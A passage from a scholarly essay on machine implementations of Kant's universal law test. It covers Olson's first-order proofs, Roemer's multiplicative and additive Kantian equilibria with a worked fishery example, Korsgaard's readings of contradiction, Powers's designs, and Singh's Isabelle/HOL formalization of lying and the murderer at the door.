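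Olson could reply that Karli cannot rule out becoming somebody's victim. He already defends the assumption that she has a rival in the same way, by pointing out that she can never be certain she has none. The contradiction returns if we add the background fact that some job-seeker would pick Karli as a victim. This addition is reasonable, but somebody has to think of it, most likely a programmer who has seen the system permit a murder and recognized the mistake.

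Another possible repair is to put "for all" in front of every variable, wherever the name appears. Karli's simpler maxim would then yield a world in which everyone who wants a secure job murders everyone, and it would fail the test again. But the repair would also reject, for no moral reason, the maxim of a man who marries Jan in order to have a family. Olson's rule turns that maxim into the harmless law that everyone who wants a family marries someone, whereas the repaired rule turns it into the law that everyone who wants a family marries everyone. "Someone" is usually the better choice, but it is the wrong one for the murder.

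The false promise is less sensitive to how the maxim is described than murder, where it matters very much who the victim is. If Karli's purpose is to get travel money *from Jan*, then Jan moves into the "for all" group and the law is that people lie to whoever they want travel money from. The maxim fails either way, because Olson assumes that lenders believe such promises only if nobody is breaking them. One false promise anywhere produces the contradiction, so it makes no difference who hears it.

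Something similar happens with refusing help. Olson's system rejects the maxim of never helping anyone, adopted for the sake of leisure. But if Karli's maxim is only to not help Jan, the rule gives a world in which everyone who wants leisure leaves someone unhelped. People in that world can still get help from somebody else, so no contradiction follows. This result suits a wide duty, but the maxim would also pass if Jan were drowning in front of Karli and nobody else were near.

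Olson knows that his system depends on how people describe actions. He notes that the system may permit the murder of Jan if we describe it as "karli destroys a collection of cells," which is true. Most readers would reject that description at once because it hides the murder. The problem is harder to spot with the maxim about securely holding the job, because that maxim hides nothing about what Karli does to Jan.

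### Adding and scaling in Kantian equilibrium

Economists have faced the same choice in a setting where we can measure its effects. The Yale political scientist and economist John Roemer proposed that people sometimes cooperate because, when thinking of changing their behaviour, they consider what would happen if everyone made the same change. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, nobody would gain by changing their action alone, whereas in what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want everyone to change their actions "in like manner."

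Suppose that one fisher catches 3 tons, another catches 1.5, and the first is thinking of catching 3.3. If everyone did the same, the second fisher's catch would depend on how the first fisher's increase is described. It would be 1.8 tons if everyone added 0.3 tons, but 1.65 tons if everyone increased their catch by a tenth.

In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) defined an equilibrium as an outcome where no player would like all players to multiply their contributions by the same factor. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) called this the *multiplicative* version and introduced an *additive* one, in which everyone adds or subtracts the same amount. He credits the additive version to the economist Joaquim Silvestre.

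The two versions can be compared with a small example. Fisher 1 catches x₁ tons and fisher 2 catches x₂ tons, for a total of X. Each ton earns 12 − X, so every extra ton that one fisher catches lowers what both earn per ton. Fishing also takes effort, which costs fisher i an amount aᵢxᵢ²/2, where a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. (Fisher 2 perhaps has a worse boat.) Fisher i's payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ(12 − X) − aᵢxᵢ²/2

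**Scaling.** If both fishers multiply their catches by r, fisher i gets rxᵢ(12 − rX) − aᵢr²xᵢ²/2. In equilibrium neither wants r to be anything but 1, so the derivative with respect to r must be zero at r = 1:

12xᵢ − 2xᵢX − aᵢxᵢ² = 0

Dividing by xᵢ gives aᵢxᵢ = 12 − 2X. Fisher 1 therefore catches 12 − 2X and fisher 2 catches half as much, 6 − X. These add up to X, so X = 18 − 3X and X = 4.5. The catches are 3 and 1.5.

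**Adding.** If both fishers add r tons, the total rises by 2r and fisher i gets (xᵢ + r)(12 − X − 2r) − aᵢ(xᵢ + r)²/2. The derivative must now be zero at r = 0:

12 − X − 2xᵢ − aᵢxᵢ = 0

This gives xᵢ = (12 − X)/(2 + aᵢ), so fisher 1 catches a third of 12 − X and fisher 2 catches a quarter. Then X = 7(12 − X)/12, so X = 84/19, or about 4.42. Fisher 1 catches about 2.53 and fisher 2 catches about 1.89.

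The table compares these with the Nash equilibrium, in which each fisher takes the other's catch as given.

| | Catch of fisher 1 | Catch of fisher 2 | Payoff of fisher 1 | Payoff of fisher 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.27 | 2.18 | 16.07 | 9.52 | 25.59 |
| Scaling | 3.00 | 1.50 | 18.00 | 9.00 | 27.00 |
| Adding | 2.53 | 1.89 | 15.96 | 10.77 | 26.73 |

Both versions stop the fishers from overfishing and raise the total payoff. But fisher 1 does much better under scaling, while fisher 2 does better under adding. Fisher 2 ends up about half a unit worse off under scaling than if neither had universalized, and fisher 1 ends up slightly worse off under adding.

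The disagreement comes from the difference between the fishers. If both had a cost of a = 1, scaling and adding would each give them a catch of 2.4. Computer scientists can avoid the problem by studying identical agents. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning algorithm for symmetric games and tests it on a simulated fishery. Five agents choose their catches each month, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. With the shared version of the algorithm, each agent took 10 tons from a full lake and the fishery lasted 12 months, for a total of 120 tons each. Ordinary independent learners emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. In such a game, "what if everyone did this?" can mean that everyone asks for the same catch, but it is less clear what it should mean for agents with different boats or needs.

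### What Roemer and his critics make of the choice

Roemer's 2012 paper suggests choosing between scaling and adding based on how the group divides what it produces. He proves that scaling leads to an efficient outcome when people receive output in proportion to their effort, and that adding does so when they share the output equally. An outcome is efficient if no other combination of efforts and shares would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Our fishers keep what they earn, so scaling is the efficient choice, and its total of 27 is the highest they can reach. If they pooled their earnings and split them in half, adding would lead them to the same catches of 3 and 1.5.

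Roemer defines a continuum of rules between scaling and adding. For any β ≥ 0, everyone multiplies their effort by r and then adds (r − 1)β. This is scaling when β is zero, and it approaches adding as β grows. Each of these rules is efficient for some way of dividing the output, though Roemer suspects that the ones in between are "too arcane for human societies."

This gives a group a reason to prefer one rule, namely that it has good results. A Kantian could not use that reason to decide how to universalize a maxim, because the universal law test is supposed to determine what is right without first comparing outcomes.

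*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) describes a more general objection that the economist Itai Sher raised in 2020, and Roemer's reply. Sher pointed out that relabeling the actions in a game without changing anyone's payoffs does not move the Nash equilibrium but can move the Kantian one. Sher concluded that people's preferences are not enough for Kantian equilibrium, which also needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions. Roemer accepted that the equilibrium can move but did not see this as simply a defect. In his view, Kantian cooperation involves finding the relevant symmetry in a situation, so the description of the actions is part of the model's moral content.

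Sloev and Lianos show that the problem comes up in ordinary cases. In their example, two countries both benefit from cutting emissions, but one can cut them more cheaply. "Doing our part" could mean that both countries scale up either their cuts or their spending by the same factor. If they scale up cuts, the payoffs are about 2.19 for the lower-cost country and 1.83 for the other. If they scale up spending, each gets about 2.03. Both countries do better than in the Nash equilibrium either way, but the lower-cost country would prefer to measure contributions by cuts, and the other by spending.

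Roemer's reply to Sher resembles Hoesch and Sticker's concession about maxims: the universalizing step, too, relies on a moral judgment made earlier.

Scaling also depends on where we start counting, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) proves that, in the class of games it studies, moving the starting point can turn any efficient outcome in which everyone takes some action into a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In our fishing example, if we count fisher 1's catch only above the first 0.63 tons, a catch of 2.53 tons counts as 1.89, the same as fisher 2's catch. Scaling then changes both catches by the same amount, so it supports the outcome that adding gave us before.

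Sloev and Lianos welcome this, because a society can choose the starting point that leads to the outcome it considers fair and leave efficiency to Kantian reasoning. But then universalizing does not help decide what is fair, which many people would want a moral test to do.

The starting point also affects whether others can exploit a Kantian. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), Sloev and Lianos pair a Kantian with a selfish player who contributes to a public good only as much as serves his own interest. If the Kantian scales whole contributions, she gives more than the selfish player and is worse off than if both had been selfish. If she scales only what people give above the selfish amount, his contribution counts as zero and remains zero when scaled, so she gives no more than he does and he can't free-ride on her. Two Kantians can still reach the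 efficient outcome this way.

A Kantian player might choose the scale on which she universalizes for her own benefit. *Moral Geometry* (2026) studies a game in which a Kantian picks this scale and an ordinary player sees her choice and adjusts. It concludes that the Kantian's principle "becomes a flexible strategic instrument." She sincerely applies the test to everyone alike, but she chooses what counts as alike, which is close to what John Doe did when he wrote his name into his maxim.

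Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, argues that any judgment that two people are acting alike presupposes some measure for comparing them, and that Roemer's measures can be unfair. In his example, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 can contribute to a public good. Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium has each of them give half their income, which lowers the poorer person's payoff from 1.5 in the Nash equilibrium to 1 and raises the richer person's from 2.25 to 3. The additive version has no equilibrium here. Grillo proposes that people act alike when their actions together give everyone an equal gain over the Nash equilibrium, or gains in some fixed proportion, so that nobody loses by cooperating. However, equal gains require comparing how much different people benefit, and fixed proportions require someone to choose the proportions.

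*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) notes that Roemer himself recognises that the connection to Kant is loose, and Grillo considers this kind of reasoning closer to rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by the results of everyone following them. Roemer's fishers consult their own preferences about the universalized world, whereas Karli looks for a contradiction in it. But both have to construct that world first, and for that they need to know what would count as someone else doing the same thing.

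## Finding a contradiction in the universalized world

After Karli has turned her false promise into a universal law, she still has to check whether she can consistently will both the law and her own plan. Kant wrote that the law would make both the promise and its purpose impossible, but he did not say which impossibility makes the maxim wrong. The distinction hardly matters for a false promise, because a promise that nobody accepts gets nobody a loan, but it matters a great deal for a killing, which would still be possible if everyone killed.

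In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) compares logical, teleological and practical accounts of the contradiction and defends the practical one. She finds language in Kant that supports each and suspects he never noticed the differences, so she relies mainly on philosophical argument rather than on his texts.

### Why killing troubles the logical reading

On the logical reading, a maxim fails when the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. Karli has to imagine a world where everyone who wants travel money, including her, falsely promises to repay a loan. But people in that world break these promises so often that lenders no longer accept them, and the practice of promising to repay has disappeared. She would therefore have to imagine people making a kind of promise that no longer exists.

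The argument works because promising is a practice, an activity that exists only as long as people generally follow its rules. Killing, by contrast, is possible because of how bodies work, and it would remain possible however common it became. Korsgaard calls promising a "conventional" action and killing a "natural" one, and she considers natural actions the most damaging problem for the logical reading.

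Korsgaard discusses a case from the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, in which a woman considers killing any baby she gives birth to that weighs less than six pounds. We can easily imagine every mother doing this. Korsgaard objects that the maxim gives no reason for the killing, so she replaces it with a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. We can also imagine a world where everyone follows this maxim, though it would be horrible.

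Dietrichson tried to rule out parents' killing their children by finding a contradiction in the will. But that would make sparing children a wide duty, which would let parents choose how often to refrain from killing them, and nobody thinks parents may do that. Korsgaard adds that Kant's duties of virtue require people to hold certain ends, which the law cannot force them to do, whereas it may rightly force them not to commit murder.

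### Purposes in nature

The simplest teleological (purpose-based) reading assigns a natural purpose to each instinct and type of action. A maxim fails if universalizing it would leave the instinct or action badly suited to that purpose. If promising exists to create trust and let people cooperate, it would serve this purpose poorly in a world of false promises.

In Kant's suicide example, a man in misery wants to end his life out of self-love. Kant thinks the function of self-love is to make us preserve and improve our lives, so he sees a contradiction in a system of nature in which the same feeling leads people to end their lives. This argument can cover natural actions such as killing because it does not require them to become impossible.

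Korsgaard replies that nothing commits the suicidal man to the instinct for self-preservation or its purpose. He does not plan to use it, and he can consistently wish that nature had never given it to anyone. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton offered a different version, in which a rational person wills a harmony of human purposes. But he admitted that his argument against false promises assumes that keeping promises is essential to that harmony. A programmer who followed either version would need a list of purposes that nature or reason assigns to us, and anyone who disliked a verdict could dispute the list.

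### The agent's own purpose

Korsgaard's practical reading judges a maxim by the purpose the agent has already written into it. The maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve that purpose once everyone used the act for it. Karli wants money, and her false promise works only because most borrowers are honest. The test forbids acts that work only because they are exceptions.

Korsgaard bases this on Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. A person who wills an end, rather than just wishing for it, sees herself as the one who will cause it. Karli's plan therefore relies on the causal claim that a false promise will get her money. But by willing the universal law, she wills a world in which that claim is false.

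This gives Korsgaard an answer to Hegel, who said that a world without deposits or promises contains no contradiction. Even if he is right, Karli plans to use a promise, so she needs promises to work. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley made the opposite complaint, that the test forbids too much. He argued that if everyone helped the poor, there would soon be no poor people left to help, so the maxim of helping them would destroy itself. On the practical reading this is no problem, because the purpose of helping them was to relieve poverty.

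Korsgaard tests killing with the example of someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the person ahead. If everyone used murder to get jobs, it would still kill people, but anyone who wanted the murderer's job would murder the murderer. One could object that the maxim's purpose was to get a job, not to stay alive. Korsgaard replies that people have to be alive to hold a job, and that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. She also compares the murderer to someone who cheats on an entrance exam. Schools would stop using the exam if everyone cheated, and employers might similarly keep the candidates' identities secret if everyone murdered for jobs.

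She admits that "a great deal depends here on what the purpose is taken to be." If the murderer only wants the rival dead, universal murder does not frustrate that purpose. The same is true of killing for revenge or out of hatred, and of suicide to escape misery, so these cases involve no contradiction on the practical reading.

Her own example of the crying child seems to be another failure. If all parents killed children who cried too much, the parent would still get to sleep, and the law would not put adults in danger. (A parent who had cried a lot as a baby might not have lived to adopt the maxim, but that is a strange reason for the killing to be wrong.)

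### Willing the maxim and the law at the same time

A more recent reading emphasizes the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula. On this reading, the contradiction is between Karli's willing that she act on her maxim and her willing that the maxim be a universal law. If it were, nobody could get money by making a false promise. Karli therefore wills both that she get money this way and that nobody get money this way, which is a contradiction in the ordinary sense. Everyone in the universalized world knows the law, so lenders would dismiss her promise at once, and she does not need to predict how trust would decline over the years.

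This reading can also explain what is wrong with never helping others, provided that the man who refuses to help wants others to help him. He wills that others help him and that nobody help anyone. But this contradiction arises only if his maxim includes his wish for help. If he writes down only that he will not help others, we have to find the contradiction somewhere else.

It is harder to find a contradiction in maxims of killing. Someone who murders to get a job wills, when her maxim is universalized, both that she keep the job and that the next candidate murder her. These conflict only because she wants to keep the job. A parent who kills a crying child does not seem to will anything inconsistent.

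| Reading | A maxim fails if | False promise | Murdering a rival for a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | nobody can conceive of everyone doing the act | Fails, because promises to repay would no longer exist | No contradiction in conception, because people could still kill each other |
| Teleological | the act or instinct would no longer suit its natural purpose | Fails, if promising exists to create trust | Fails, if we accept a natural purpose that murder defeats, such as happiness |
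| Practical | the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose | Fails, because lenders would not believe the promise | Fails, if the purpose includes keeping the job |
| Simultaneous willing | willing it for oneself conflicts with willing it as a law | Fails, because the agent wills that she succeed and that nobody succeed | Fails, if the agent also wills to keep the job |

All four can reject the false promise, which makes it a poor example for choosing among them.

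### Three designs for a machine

Powers sketched three ways for a computer to apply Kant's formula in 2006, which he called mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

To test a maxim for mere consistency, the program would deduce what follows from the maxim and a set of facts, then classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) worried that such a test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only "obviously contradictory maxims." It would forbid a maxim of getting a loan that nobody gives me, but not Karli's maxim, since logic alone does not rule out a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise and gets the money. To find a contradiction there, we have to add that lenders do not lend to people they disbelieve. Powers considered supporting the test with subsidiary maxims and other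 "buttressing" rules.

**Commonsense reasoning.** Everyday rules have exceptions, so this design would use defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Powers cites the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which a program can adopt a conclusion unless it conflicts with the program's other information. The program might start from the rule that lenders normally believe promises to repay and conclude that Jan will believe Karli. If it then received information that everyone in Karli's position lies, it would withdraw the conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove old conclusions, which never happens in classical logic. It suits the false promise well because universal lying overrides the rule, while a single lie does not. But someone has to write the rules and decide which takes priority when two conflict, such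 as "lenders trust their friends" and "lenders distrust people who have no money."

A coherence design would compare a new maxim with the maxims the machine already holds. It borrows from belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it, and Powers cites the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's work on the subject. A machine with a maxim of repaying its debts could reject the false promise without knowing anything about lenders. However, a machine that started with a swindler's maxims might reject honesty because it conflicts with them. Standard belief revision theory also always accepts the new belief and gives up old ones to resolve the conflict, whereas a moral test has to be able to refuse a new maxim. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that it is unclear how a machine would carry out the update.

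*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* points out that Powers did not work out any of these designs in detail. He also did not supply a program. Olson's logic is closest to mere consistency with added facts, and it is detailed enough for us to check how much its results depend on those facts.

### The false-promise proof, line by line

Olson uses the practical reading. (Singh does too, but she writes a definition of effectiveness into her system, while Olson derives it from rules about willing.) His proof uses R2, R3 and R6 from the list below, and R5 will matter when we check it:

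- **R2:** An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- **R3:** If one statement implies another, an agent who wills the first also wills the second.
- **R5:** If an agent acts on a maxim, the agent does the act and wills the purpose.
- **R6:** If an agent acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

He also gives the system three background facts about Karli's world:

**B1.** Somebody else wants travel money.

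∃a₁ [ a₁ ≠ karli ∧ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) ]

**B2.** A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the person who hears it believes it.

∀a₁, a₂ [ Causes(Does(a₁, promise(a₂)), HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂)) ]

**B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

∀a₂ [ BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂)) → ∀a₃, a₄ ¬Does(a₃, falsePromise(a₄)) ]

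The term *promise(a₂)* specifies who hears the promise but not who makes it. The logic therefore has only one "promise to Jan", so Jan cannot believe an honest friend's promise while doubting Karli's.

Karli's maxim M is to make a false promise to Jan in order to have travel money. Its universal law UL(M), which Olson gets by replacing names with variables, is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof assumes that Karli wills both and derives a contradiction:

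1. Karli wills UL(M).
2. B1 says that somebody else wants travel money, so under UL(M) that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
3. By B3, nobody in such a world believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
4. By B2, a promise that nobody believes does not get anyone travel money. By R3, Karli wills that promising to repay is not a way to get it.
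5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan will not get her travel money.
6. By R2, she does not will that it will get her travel money.
7. Karli also wills M.
8. By R6, acting on M implies that her false promise gets her travel money. By R3, she wills that it does.
9. Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

This follows Korsgaard's argument closely. Line 8 contains the causal claim that Karli's plan relies on, and line 5 contains its denial.

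### A contradiction without the universal law

B3 is a much stronger claim than the argument needs. Real lenders know that some borrowers lie, but they still make loans. In Olson's world, a single false promise anywhere ends all belief in promises to repay, and Karli's own lie is a false promise.

The same contradiction follows without the universal law UL(M) or B1. Suppose only that Karli wills M. By R5, acting on M means that she makes a false promise to Jan. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay, and by B2, no such promise gets anyone travel money. But by R6, Karli's promise gets her travel money. By R3, Karli wills each of these consequences, so she wills both that her promise gets her travel money and that it doesn't, which R2 forbids.

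The proof is valid, but the universal law adds nothing to it. Karli's maxim fails because Olson's facts describe a world in which no lie of this kind could succeed. By contrast, the lie told by Kant's borrower would work, and the problem appears only when he imagines everyone else telling it.

B3 can also lead the system to forbid honest borrowing. Suppose we add the true statement that some stranger once broke a promise to repay. Karli now plans to borrow money from Jan by making a promise that she intends to keep. B2 and B3 imply that her promise cannot get her the money, but R6 implies that it does if she acts on her maxim. Because of the stranger's broken promise, the system finds a contradiction and forbids her to borrow honestly.

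Any plan that would not work fails the test in the same way. If Karli takes vitamins to cure a cold and the system's facts include that vitamins do not cure colds, the test makes taking them impermissible, even though Karli has only made a mistake about medicine. A programmer could catch such cases by first testing each maxim against the facts without its universal law. A contradiction at that stage shows only that the plan would not work, so only a contradiction that appears after adding the law should count morally. With this extra check, Olson's system would stop classifying the false promise as morally wrong unless somebody also repaired B3.

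Olson recognises part of the problem. Citing Powers, he notes that promising survives occasional violations and that "all" and "some" cannot capture this. He plans to add generalized quantifiers, which would let the logic express "few" and "most."

If we rewrite B3 so that lenders believe promises to repay as long as most such promises are honest, Karli's single lie no longer produces a contradiction, which is an improvement. But her universal law applies only to people who want travel money. If most borrowers want money for houses or medical bills, most promises will still be honest even when every traveller lies. Lenders will go on believing them, and Karli's maxim will pass the test.

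We could instead say that lenders believe promises from people who want travel money as long as most of *those* people are honest. The maxim then fails again, provided that lenders can tell what the money is for. B1 also has to change, because we need at least two other people who want travel money. If there is only one, Karli's lie makes half of the group dishonest, and we get a contradiction before universalizing the maxim.

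Under the original B3, it made little difference whether the law covered people who want money for travel or people who want it for any purpose, but with "most," that choice can decide the verdict. This brings back Parfit's rarity objection, because a liar with an unusual enough reason for borrowing would have too few imitators to damage trust.

### Murder and refusing help

Olson's murder proof does better on this check. Under the universal law, a rival for the job murders Karli, so her plan fails, while her maxim implies that it works. If we remove the universal law, nothing in the remaining facts implies that anyone murders Karli, and the contradiction disappears.

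The third proof is about gaining leisure by never helping anyone. It relies on the premises that nobody stays alive without help and that willing requires being alive. Olson adds the background fact that all agents want leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Karli therefore wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

Olson calls this a contradiction in the will, because it defeats Karli's being alive rather than the purpose in her maxim. He classes the contradictions about promises and murder as contradictions in conception, because they concern whether the act brings about its purpose. He says his logic can use this difference to sort strict duties from wide ones.

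Kant thought that a world without help could exist, but Olson's facts rule it out. If everyone wants leisure, everyone is alive, and so everyone gets help from somebody. Under the universal law, however, nobody gets any. The law is therefore inconsistent with the facts even before we consider what Karli wills, so the contradiction looks more like one in conception than one in will.

The definitions also have a technical problem. Olson's logic includes the rules of classical logic, in which every statement follows from a contradiction. Once a maxim fails in any way, we can therefore derive both the kind of contradiction that marks a strict duty and the kind that marks a wide one. Whether the duty is classed as strict or wide depends on which contradiction the person writing the proof chose to derive. A program would need another rule about how it reached the contradiction.

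The duty Olson derives in the third proof is also odd, because it requires Karli to help some agent or other *in order to have time for leisure*. He defines an obligation by reversing the act in a forbidden maxim and keeping the purpose. Since Karli may not refuse to help for the sake of leisure, she must help for that same purpose. Kant's duty to help others does not have this purpose, and helping a friend move house usually leaves a person with less leisure.

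Suppose we add to the system the true statement that helping people does not cause Karli to have leisure time. By R6, a maxim of helping people for leisure implies that helping does cause leisure, so the maxim is impermissible. But the proof that she must act on it still holds, so Karli is now obligated to act on a maxim that she may not act on.

### What the background facts decide

If we delete B1, B2 and B3, the false promise passes the test, because nothing then connects one person's lie with another person's trust. Karli can therefore will a world in which everyone lies for travel money and gets it. Powers worried about this case. The system permits a maxim when no contradiction follows from it, so a missing fact can make it permit a maxim it would otherwise prohibit.

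A programmer also cannot always be sure that no contradiction follows. A program can show that a maxim fails by finding a contradiction. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows in first-order logic, which Olson's logic includes. In practice, a verdict of "permissible" might mean only that the program had not found a contradiction when its search ended.

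Small changes to the facts can also change the result. Suppose Jan is a generous friend who would lend Karli money even if she doubted the promise. B2 is then false and the proof stops at line 4, so the false promise passes the test, although Karli is still lying to her friend.

Olson describes B1 through B3 as the facts "necessary for this case", and he introduces them after noting that the false promise is intuitively impermissible. This is reasonable in a demonstration meant to show that the logic can reach the right answer. A machine in a new situation would not know the right answer in advance, so it would need facts that somebody had chosen without knowing the verdict, or a way to choose them itself.

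Olson also says that some of his facts are strong assumptions. He defends B1 by pointing out that Karli can never be certain that nobody else wants travel money. But her uncertainty shows only that somebody might want it, and B1 is the stronger claim that somebody does. If uncertainty were enough to justify adding a fact, we could also add that somebody is making a false promise, since Karli cannot be certain that nobody is. Under B3, she could then never borrow money honestly. Someone therefore has to decide which of the things Karli cannot rule out should count as facts.

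Korsgaard argues that Kant's test must not rely on an idea of rational willing that already has moral content, or the argument would be circular. B1 through B3 meet this condition in one sense, since none of them mentions right or wrong. But a system cannot hold every fact about the world, so the programmer selects the ones that matter. A programmer who wanted the false promise to pass could leave out B2 without writing anything false.

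## Machine-checked verdicts on lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh wrote the universal law test in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover. Theorem provers are programs that check each step of a proof against the rules of a logic and can also search for proofs. They can confirm that a verdict follows from a set of definitions and assumptions, but not that the definitions mean what their author intended.

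### How the system works

Singh built on an existing library for a dyadic deontic logic that José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed to handle duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, such as a duty to apologize for a broken promise. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent set out the theory behind the library in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018). They treat each sentence as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, where it is true. A function called *ob* takes a context and returns everything that is obligatory in it. "You ought to apologize, given that you broke your promise" is true if the set of worlds where you apologize is among the sets *ob* returns for the worlds where you broke your promise. One condition on *ob* is that nothing impossible is ever obligatory. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent prove that a sentence is valid in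 the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in the higher-order logic that Isabelle uses, so Isabelle's results also hold in the deontic logic.

Singh's own formalization adds about 100 lines. In her maxims (C, A, G), only the act A has a blank for a person. For a maxim M, a person s and possible worlds w, she gives these definitions:

| Term | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
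| s wills M | ∀w (C → A(s)) w | Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act. |
| M is effective for s | ∀w (will M s ↔ G) w | The goal comes about if s wills the maxim, and not otherwise. |
| M is not universalizable | ∀w (∀p will M p) → ¬ effective M s | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective. |
| M is well-formed | ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w | The circumstances do not already contain the goal or the act. |

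She then adds the Formula of Universal Law, on Korsgaard's practical reading, as an axiom: any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

Singh used Nitpick, a tool that searches for small counterexamples, to check the axiom. Without the axiom, Nitpick found a counterexample with one person and one world, which shows that the deontic logic does not already contain Kant's formula. With the axiom, it found a model with two people and one world, so the axiom does not contradict the logic.

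Singh herself discovered the need for well-formedness when she found that the system became inconsistent if the axiom also applied to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." The inconsistency probably comes from the ban on impossible obligations. Anyone who is eating breakfast is already acting on this maxim, so prohibiting it would require the impossible. Because a maxim like this cannot guide anybody's action, Singh takes the discovery as a sign that automated ethics can help philosophers as well as machines.

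### Lies and jokes

Some critics argue that Kant's prohibition on lying would also forbid jokes that involve saying something false. Korsgaard replies that lies depend on deception, whereas the purpose of a joke is to amuse. Singh builds this reply into two definitions, one for maxims about lying and one for maxims about joking. In both, the act is knowingly uttering a falsehood, but only the goal of a lie requires that someone believe it.

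She also assumes what she calls the convention of trust: if everyone falsely utters a certain statement, nobody believes it. The argument for the two verdicts is supposed to go like this:

1. Everyone wills the maxim, so everyone utters the false statement.
2. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it.
3. If the goal requires belief, the goal fails and the system prohibits the maxim.
4. If the goal does not require belief, nothing so far defeats it.

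A lie and a joke can use the same words, so which one a maxim describes depends on how someone writes the goal. Suppose Maya tells her brother on April Fools' Day that the airline has cancelled their flight. She wants him to believe it for a minute so that the family can laugh. If her goal is written as "to make him believe that the flight is off," her maxim is a lie, but if it is written as "to make the family laugh," it is arguably a joke. Both descriptions are accurate, and the proof assistant Isabelle cannot determine which one to use.

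A false promise can also fit the definition of a joke. John Doe knowingly utters a falsehood in order to have money, but having money does not strictly require that anyone believe him. Most lenders would need to believe him in practice, but a generous friend might lend to him anyway, or he could find the money in the street. Unless the programmer adds that John's goal depends on belief, the maxim meets both conditions for a joke. Singh acknowledges that her definition is thin and does not mention humour.

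Korsgaard's way of separating lies from jokes may also not have been Kant's. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), Kant's central definitions of lying leave out the traditional "intention to deceive," and he seems to have thought that a person can lie without it. If so, he could not have held that a false statement is a lie because the speaker aims to be believed. Korsgaard's distinction might still be the better one, but someone has to defend it before programming it into a machine.

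### The murderer at the door

In Singh's version of this case, a murderer called Bill knocks on your door and asks about Sara, his intended victim. Sara is in the house, and you could protect her by saying she is out. Cambridge University Press traces the case to the Hebrew Bible and to Xenophon, and notes that Augustine treated it formally. It was a stock example in academic debates by Kant's time, but readers often think of it as his own because he argued in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie.

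Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, sets out the argument against lying. If everyone lied to murderers who asked where their victims were, no murderer would believe the answer. Bill, the murderer, would search the house, so the lie would not protect Sara.

Korsgaard describes the lie differently. As *Kantian Maxims and Lying* observes, most murderers do not announce that they are murderers, so she assumes that Bill thinks you do not know his plan. He is deceiving you, so your maxim is to lie to a liar. If everyone lied to people they knew to be liars, Bill would still believe you, because he doesn't realise you know he is one.

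The act is the same under both descriptions, but only the second passes the universal law test. Relying on the second is odd because it omits the murder. A friend who fibs to keep your birthday party secret is also deceiving you, but most people would want a better reason than that for lying to her.

Singh formalizes Korsgaard's argument with three common-sense assumptions:

- If the lie protects Sara, Bill believes that she is not at home.
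- If one person thinks that another is uttering a sentence as a lie, the first person does not believe the sentence.
- If everyone acts on a maxim, people know it. Someone who thinks that you believe the circumstances hold will expect you to do the act.

Singh considers the third assumption the heaviest. Isabelle then proves, without using any of the three, that the lie is permissible. Singh notes this in a comment at the end of the proof, explaining that the assumptions are "not strong enough to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar."

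That would explain why Isabelle could not prove that the lie is prohibited. Proving that it is permitted is a separate task, which requires premises. The proof uses two, that the *murderer's* maxim is well-formed and that a murderer is at the door. Neither concerns what Bill believes about you, which is central to Korsgaard's argument. The circumstance in the formal maxim is also still that a murderer is at the door, rather than that someone is lying to you.

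The proof therefore also applies to a case Korsgaard excludes. According to Singh, Korsgaard accepts that her argument does not cover a murderer who openly states his intentions, and she thinks the right response to him is to refuse to answer. But if we add the assumption that Bill knows you have recognised him, the proof of permission still holds, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof in Isabelle's logic.

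### What the proofs actually use

The proof about lying also leaves out the assumptions that seem to matter most. It starts from five:

1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. It is well-formed for everyone.
3. It is a maxim about lying.
4. The convention of trust holds.
5. The circumstances hold at every world.

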